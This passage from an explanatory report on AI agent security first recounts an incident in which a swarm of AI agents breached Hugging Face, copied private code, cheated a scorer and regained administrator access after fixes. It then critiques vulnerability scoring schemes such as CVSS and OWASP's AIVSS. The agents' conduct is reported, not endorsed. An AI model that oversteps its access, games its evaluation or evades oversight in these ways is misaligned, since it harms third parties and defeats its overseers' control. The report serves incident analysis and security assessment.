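Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

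#### How far to trust the account

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's technical report, so the account of what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

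The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for a person to read in the time available. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and found errors in its work. About a tenth of the agents' activity on the board was missing, and about 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified in small experiments. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the conclusions about motives.

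### What numbers and communication added

Having more agents makes it more likely that at least one of them finds a way in. If the agents can communicate, different agents can find different parts of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack needs three separate discoveries and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making any one of them.

- A single agent has about a 1 in 8 million chance of making all three.
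- Among 1,200 agents that can't communicate, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 0.015%.
- If the 1,200 agents share everything, the chance that the group makes all three is about 99.3%.

In this example, the extra agents multiply the chance of success by 1,200, and communication multiplies it by a further 6,000 or more. The calculation overstates the real effect because it assumes that agents make discoveries independently, while copies of one model tend to find and miss the same things. On 9 July, for instance, two of OpenAI's agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes.

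#### One agent's discovery became available to all

About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the effort against Hugging Face before an agent confirmed the attack through the uploaded dataset. The share then rose to more than 90%. According to OpenAI's table of events, the first production credentials were on the board 26 minutes after the server exposed its secrets.

The messages rarely worked as orders. METR used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. An agent could have several reasons. METR did not check these labels carefully, but if they are roughly right, most agents already wanted to cheat and the board gave them the means. A worm, by contrast, has to get each new agent to serve an attacker's purpose.

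#### Work continued after agents stopped and paths closed

The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time for a reason METR could not determine. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents were still copying private code from Hugging Face the next day.

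On 19 July, after the attack had ended, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to make themselves administrators again.

The rebuild of 6 July erased the old messages and blocked the known flaws, yet agents were back on the internet within two days. Shared notes don't explain their return, because these agents could not have read the old board. OpenAI points out that it had trained the research model while earlier agents were using the store in this way, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. A single agent running on that model might also have looked for a new route.

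#### A shared service joined separate agents

OpenAI had started the agents in separate runs, each with its own task. A diagram of the system would have shown thousands of single agents that happened to install software from the same place. The agents became a swarm when they began using that place to communicate. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

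The swarm had no appointed orchestrator, but some agents took on a similar role. The second agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. A security review that looked only at the intended links between agents would have missed this structure. To find it, the reviewer would also have had to check which agents could write to a service that others read.

Finding out about the scoring is the clearest example of something a lone agent could not do. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so the agent never sees what the scoring program does next. Agents near the end of their runs set up automatic messages to the board that would report on the scoring after those runs ended. Some risked failing their own tasks to do this, and one revealed the start of the command that runs the scorer.

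Communication also caused problems. Agents set off false alarms and overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages. Their traffic in early July crashed the store and exposed the administrator accounts they had created. METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

### How much one agent could have done

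A single agent could probably have done much of the harm. METR found that the same agent discovered the access keys and then developed the malicious dataset that exposed Hugging Face's production passwords. It had taken up the search for keys after another agent asked for them, but neither step required a group. Anthropic's tests support this, since each of the three victims in those tests lost data or control to an agent working alone.

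The number of servers doesn't prove that the attack needed many agents either. One agent wrote a program that let it send commands to compromised servers remotely, and a program can run on 41 servers as easily as on one. In its report, OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to a single instance of the research model, although METR attributes the key steps to at least two agents.

A lone agent would have had more difficulty matching the speed and breadth of the attack. Some agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, while others searched code, cloud accounts and databases in parallel. A lone agent's work would also have stopped when its run ended, unless it had left notes for a later agent.

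METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. However, its examples mostly concern the attempts to deceive the scorer, not the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody has reported repeating the test with the same agents but no message board, which would be the best way to measure the difference.

### Whether misconfiguration was to blame

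Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The part about the harness and operations is convincing. Claude could not have reached any of the three organisations without the open connection, and a prompt that named the permitted targets might also have kept it away from them.

Opus 4.7 and the research model had both received the same false information about the internet, but once they had evidence that their targets were real, Opus 4.7 continued and the research model stopped. The mistake doesn't explain that difference. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the three incidents because they were not a controlled comparison, but the model's behaviour clearly affected how much harm followed.

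Misconfiguration doesn't explain AISI's case well, because the internet connection worked as AISI intended. The agents lacked clear rules about how they could use it. Even without a written rule, a human tester would probably recognise that inventing people to pressure a volunteer programmer is forbidden.

OpenAI made several mistakes. It gave agents impossible tasks and a shared login, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. But OpenAI removed the shared login and blocked the known flaws before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. Better configuration would have reduced the risk, but it would not have closed that route.

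The shared store also makes it hard to separate configuration from architecture. Letting thousands of agents write to one store was a design decision, and it turned separate agents into a group. If each agent had had its own store, one might still have broken out, but it would have needed another way to pass its discoveries to the others. A few agents did exchange files through outside services, though METR estimates that this was a small share of the communication.

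Instructions may have mattered more than either. After the attack, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It reports that running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. If the result holds, the same model can be far less likely to start such an attack in a product than in a test, but the result gives little indication of how far the attack would spread once one agent had started it.

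Companies may prefer to blame a correctable setting rather than a model they sell. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers could not run the research model, and the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how its behaviour had arisen in training.

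## Scoring the same flaw in different architectures

Few companies can commission an investigation like METR's for every flaw in their AI systems, so they usually rely on a score to decide what to fix first. The standard score is CVSS. Microsoft and the NVD disagreed about EchoLeak mainly because they drew the boundary around Copilot differently. That boundary is even harder to draw for an agent that has tools and works with other agents. Under CVSS 4.0, scorers rate the harm on both sides of the boundary. AIVSS, OWASP's draft extension for agents, then adds points for features such as autonomy, memory and links to other agents.

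### How CVSS 4.0 divides the harm

CVSS version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023, according to NVD's *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*. A scorer first rates how easy the flaw is to exploit, using five ratings listed in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on particular conditions, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do anything.

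The scorer then rates the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for subsequent systems, which the flaw harms indirectly. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, includes human safety under subsequent systems. These ratings replace the old "scope" setting, which Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* describes as confusing and hard to measure in regular use.

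Two OWASP examples show the effect. In one, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and misuses them on the system it manages. In the other, an attacker takes over an orchestrator and, through it, the agents it directs. Both flaws get the highest harm ratings for the vulnerable system, but only the second also gets them for subsequent systems. The first scores 8.7 and the second 9.4, although the second is harder to exploit because the attacker must already be on a nearby network.

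These are base scores, which measure severity rather than risk and don't depend on the environment where the vulnerable system runs, according to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). A company can add its own environmental ratings, but if it doesn't, CVSS uses default values and still produces a complete score. A flaw in a widely used model could therefore keep the same score whether a company runs the model in a chatbot or gives it access to a command line.

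### How AIVSS adds the architecture

Version 0.8 of AIVSS, announced in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026), treats an agent's capabilities as "force multipliers" that make an existing flaw more dangerous. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP calls it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor.

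To score a flaw, an assessor rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor gets 0 if the agent doesn't have the characteristic, 0.5 if it has it in a limited form and 1 if it has it in full. The formula is

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

- CVSS is the flaw's base score under version 4.0. OWASP doesn't allow scores from version 3.1.
- *F* is the sum of the ten factors, so it runs from 0 to 10.
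- *T*, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- *M*, the mitigation factor, is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and someone has tested them.

10 − CVSS is the gap between the flaw's base score and the maximum. The agent's features add part of that gap to the score, and *M* then reduces the total. The defaults are 0.97 for *T* and 1 for *M*. OWASP sets *T* so high because many attacks on agents are ordinary text, which an attacker can easily reuse.

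The result is rated using the same bands as CVSS: Low below 4.0, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0. OWASP's database flaw becomes Critical only if *F* is at least 5.

### A worked example

Suppose the flaw that lets in the supplier's hidden instruction has a CVSS score of 5.0. The table gives ratings for four systems that might contain the flaw.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Assistant | Coding agent | Crew | Swarm |
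|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without approval | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives plans and tool use | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Broad information about its surroundings drives decisions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak safeguards | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
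| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles while running | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex orchestration, a swarm or a market | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
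| **Sum (*F*)** | | **3** | **7.5** | **8.5** | **10** |

The assistant uses an employee's mail and files to answer questions. Its tools are read-only, which the rubric rates as 0. It gets half a point for language because it uses language to find and explain information, not to carry out actions. It also gets half a point each for its narrow context, limited variation in its answers, partial logs, memory that lasts only one session, and taking on the permissions of whichever employee is asking.

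The coding agent runs commands on a programmer's computer without approval and keeps notes between sessions. It gets full points for seven factors and half a point for opacity, because its logs record what it did but not always why. It scores 0 for identity because it always uses the programmer's account.

The crew combines this coding agent with a reader and an orchestrator. Each member deals with only one or two known agents, which scores half a point under the rubric. The crew also switches between a few fixed roles, which adds another half point. In the swarm, many agents share logins and coordinate in ways their owner can't trace, so it gets full points for everything.

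With *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1, the coding agent's score is 5 + 5 × 0.75 × 0.97, or 8.6. The next table shows all four systems' scores for this flaw and for a much more serious one with a CVSS score of 9.4.

| Architecture | *F* | Score if CVSS is 5.0 | Score if CVSS is 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 3 | 6.5 (Medium) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| Coding agent | 7.5 | 8.6 (High) | 9.8 (Critical) |
| Crew | 8.5 | 9.1 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) |
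| Swarm | 10 | 9.9 (Critical) | 10.0 (Critical) |

These scores are illustrative, because the flaw is invented and another assessor could reasonably choose different ratings. For the first flaw, the order of the scores is plausible, and the largest increase comes when the system becomes able to run commands.

### Problems with the scores

#### Architecture hardly counts when the base score is high

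The flaw that starts at 9.4 is Critical in both the assistant and the swarm, and its scores there differ by only 0.4 points. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so under its rules the architecture makes no difference to this flaw's severity. The same is true of any flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 or more, as long as *M* is 1.

For the most serious flaws, AIVSS scores don't show that a hijacked swarm could do far more damage than a hijacked assistant. This does little harm if the score only decides what to fix first, because a Critical flaw should be near the front of the queue anyway. But it makes the method a poor guide to design decisions, such as a company's choice between an assistant and a swarm.

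#### Other agents add very little

The multi-agent factor has the same weight as each of the other nine. When the base score is 5.0, it can add at most 0.485 points (5 × 0.1 × 0.97). The crew's two extra half points in the factor ratings add less than half a point to the final score, but that is enough to move the flaw across the boundary from High to Critical.

The factor also has only three levels, and OWASP puts complex orchestration, swarms and markets together at the top. A swarm of ten agents therefore gets the same rating as one of 1,200, as would a mesh of agents from different companies. The rating doesn't reflect the group's layout or who controls its members.

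Working in a group also can never lower a score through this factor. In the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, an orchestrator with one executor completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent. An assessor could reflect that result only by choosing a lower *M*, which OWASP allows only with evidence that the protections work.

#### The same tool can count twice

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker makes an agent use its code tools to infect internal systems. The flaw gets the highest harm ratings for the vulnerable system because the agent can run code, and for subsequent systems because the agent is connected to internal development tools. The flaw then gets a full point for tools, based on the code tools, and another for multi-agent interaction, based on the agent's links to the development pipeline.

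The repetition changes little in that example because the flaw's CVSS score is already 9.4, but it can have a larger effect on mid-range scores. OWASP tells assessors to count every system the agent can reach when they rate subsequent harm. The worked example departs from this advice by using a CVSS score of 5.0 throughout, to isolate the effect of the ten factors. If the coding agent's greater reach had raised its CVSS score to 7.0, its final score would have been 9.2 instead of 8.6, partly because the same command line would have counted in both halves of the formula.

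A sandbox can lower the score twice. An agent that acts alone only inside a sandbox gets half a point for autonomy instead of a full one, and the sandbox may also justify a lower *M*.

#### Minor flaws can get high scores

OWASP's last example involves an online assistant with no tools and no other agents. An attacker gradually shifts its goal over several sessions, and the assistant starts giving inaccurate answers. This flaw scores 2.1 (Low) under CVSS but 7.1 (High) under AIVSS.

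The assistant gets 6.5 points for its factors, more than twice as many as the assistant in the worked example. This includes a full point for self-modification, and the stated reason is that the conversation changes the assistant's goal. But under the rubric, a full point is only for systems that can change their tools or control flow, or that can write and run code. The flaw would score 6.7 with half a point for that factor and 6.3 with none, and both scores are Medium.

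The formula is a bigger problem than this one rating. OWASP speaks of multiplying a flaw's severity, but the formula adds points for the agent's features however minor the flaw is. In the swarm, the 2.1 flaw would score 9.8, slightly more than the 9.4 flaw in the assistant. Taken literally, the formula would give a score of 9.7 in the swarm even to a flaw with a CVSS score of zero.

OWASP's guidance addresses part of this objection. It says a large increase over a low CVSS score means that the main risk comes from how the company has deployed the agent, and that limiting the agent will help more than patching the flaw. The advice is reasonable for the online assistant. If its memory lasted only one session, the attacker could not build on earlier sessions, and the score would fall to 6.7 (Medium). But the advice doesn't explain why a harmless flaw should start with so many points.

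#### Some important features are missing

None of the ten factors directly measures whether an agent reads untrusted content, holds private data or can send data out. Copilot's search tools were read-only, so Copilot would probably have scored no points for tools, yet EchoLeak could send data out through an image. CVSS would count the loss of confidentiality, but the agent-specific part of the score would leave out most of what made the attack possible.

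A water-treatment agent shows a similar gap in how OWASP applies CVSS. In this example, false data leads the agent to shut off a city's water. OWASP rates the harm to the vulnerable system as severe and the harm to subsequent systems as none, even though FIRST counts human safety under subsequent systems. The CVSS score is therefore only 6.9, or Medium. AIVSS raises it to 9.2, but the increase comes from the agent's features rather than from the loss of water to residents.

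#### Protections can outweigh everything else

*M* reduces the whole score, including the CVSS part. With strong protections, no flaw can score above 6.7, so even the flaw that scored 9.4 in a swarm becomes Medium. The final score can be well below the CVSS score, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor".

With strong protections, the coding agent's 5.0 flaw scores 5.8, below the unprotected assistant's 6.5. Sometimes such a result is sensible, since a coding agent in a well-tested sandbox may be less dangerous than an assistant that can leak a company's mail. But the choice of *M* then matters more than most of the ten factors, and a company has an interest in rating its own protections as strong.

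### OWASP's caveats and an outside application

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Users should therefore not average scores and should pay attention to the severity bands instead of the decimals. OWASP regards 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because it crosses from Medium to High.

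The warning is sound, but it also applies to the inputs. The formula counts half a point for persistence the same as half a point for opacity, but OWASP gives no evidence that the two are equally dangerous. If the decimals mean little within a band, a 0.4 difference between scores in different bands also deserves some suspicion.

OWASP says the lowest value of *M*, 0.67, came from agreement among the designers and is provisional. It plans to adjust the value as companies report how well their protections work. OWASP is also developing a decision tree that would turn the scores into recommendations for a particular organisation.

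Researchers have applied an earlier version of AIVSS to several architectures. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay for purchases. Digital signatures protect each purchase after signing, but an attacker can manipulate the product catalogue or the agents' messages beforehand. The agent may then obtain a valid signature for a purchase the user never wanted.

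The researchers found 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol. They counted a deployment as a separate architecture only if it exposed at least one threat that the others did not, and they scored each threat in every architecture where it applied. Eight threats reached the High band in at least one architecture. Unlike the worked example, this approach accounts for flaws that don't exist in simpler systems.

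They used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with a separate score for the agent, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 could be scored 6.3. In version 0.8, the same flaw would score at least 8.9 unless the company had protections in place. A company that compared scores from the two versions could mistake a change in the formula for a change in its security.

Scores also vary between methods and between the people who apply them. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to language-model systems with CVSS 3.1 and with an older OWASP method whose factors include the attacker's motive. The OWASP method rated six threats Critical, while CVSS rated none that high. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that organisations can interpret the same CVSS criteria differently. Microsoft and the NVD did so with EchoLeak.

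### Rating the system instead of the flaw

A company often has to decide how to protect an agent before anyone has found a flaw in it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a scoping matrix for this purpose. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, describes its four levels:

1. No agency: a person starts the work, and the system can only read data along fixed paths.
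2. Prescribed agency: a person must approve every action.
3. Supervised agency: a person starts the work, and the system then carries it out by itself.
4. Full agency: the system starts work by itself, and people oversee only the overall strategy.

AWS recommends security controls for each level, in areas such as identity, data protection and logging. Huang objects that "no agency" is a misleading name for the first level, because a read-only system may still decide which data to look for and how to combine it. EchoLeak supports his objection, because Copilot could leak a company's sensitive files even if it had no permission to change records.

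His main criticism is that the matrix merges two questions: whether an agent can change things, and how independently it works. A fraud detector that searches payments around the clock may be fully autonomous but read-only. Another agent may be able to change customer accounts but need approval each time. These agents need different protections, and a single ladder has no obvious place for the first. Huang proposes a grid that rates the two dimensions separately and multiplies the ratings:

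| What the agent can do | Low autonomy | Medium autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The grid is clearer than the ladder, but its numbers are no more reliable than those of AIVSS. Huang argues that the read-only fraud detector is "inherently lower risk" than an agent that can write but needs approval, yet he scores the detector as the riskier of the two, at 3 against 2.

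AIVSS assessors rate autonomy and tools separately, but the total combines the two ratings. The autonomous fraud detector could get a point for autonomy and none for tools, while an agent that has powerful tools but needs approval could get the reverse, and *F* would be the same for both. Huang's grid shows the two ratings separately. Neither his grid nor the AWS ladder has a separate dimension for the number of agents, although the AWS controls include coordination between agents.

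#### An inventory of what an agent may do

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an inventory of what an agent is allowed to do, including its tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and links to other agents. The inventory is modelled on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Software then calculates a risk score from six inputs: autonomy, the most powerful tool, the sensitivity of the data, exposure to the outside, memory and weak governance.

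They tested the inventory on 13 open-source agents and agent frameworks. Seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools, which the researchers treat as a reason to review an agent first, not as proof that it is unsafe. AutoGPT had the highest score, 71 out of 100, ahead of the crew frameworks CrewAI, AutoGen and MetaGPT. This ranking is not evidence that crews are safer, because the inventory records links to other agents but the score's six inputs do not include them.

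The inventory may be more useful than the score, because it can show which powers an agent has gained since its last review. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the inventories, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their program correctly identified the type of every change. The changes were edits to a structured file, so the test doesn't show whether the program would detect a new permission that nobody had recorded.

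A second scoring method ranked the agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings). The researchers conclude that people still need to calibrate the thresholds between risk levels.

### Official guidance

The US standards agency NIST is dividing its guidance partly by architecture. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. It plans separate overlays, or adapted sets of controls, for five uses:

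- assistants and other generative AI
- predictive AI
- single agents
- multi-agent systems
- AI development

The project acquired its new name in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

NIST proposed these uses in August 2025. DHInsights reports that the single-agent group includes company copilots and coding assistants that can act autonomously. Their abilities can differ greatly, so an overlay for both would still have to distinguish an agent that searches mail from one that runs commands. The multi-agent group has a similar problem, because DHInsights describes it as agents that coordinate to complete complex workflows, which fits a crew better than a mesh whose members belong to different companies.

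When NIST renamed the project, its page had a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft overlay for agents. A company that builds a crew can therefore see that NIST considers crews a separate case, but can't yet look up the controls for them.

In May 2026, CISA and five other agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance that instead groups risks by cause: excessive privileges, poor design, unexpected behaviour, the connections between components, and difficulty establishing who or what was responsible. A single agent can have all five problems, though the last two tend to grow as agents delegate work to one another.

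The agencies especially emphasize privileges, which they say "directly determine the level of risk" that agents can introduce. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. A reviewer who rated only the tool would have seen little danger.

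They warn that one compromised agent in a group can spread false information and exploit the trust of others, but they also recommend separating agents by function and strictly limiting what passes between them. They suggest approval by several agents for decisions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well when the stakes are high.

For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This is much stricter than common practice with coding agents. The advice may be too cautious for an agent in a well-tested sandbox, but organisations can follow it without a precise score. The agencies consider existing tests so limited that it is nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security and architecture.

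They also argue that examining each component separately is not enough, because many failures arise from how components interact. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering in which analysts start with a loss they want to prevent and work backwards. For the supplier's document, the loss might be a payment to the wrong account. Analysts would look for every combination of agents, tools and approvals that could lead to it, including combinations in which no single component has a flaw to score.
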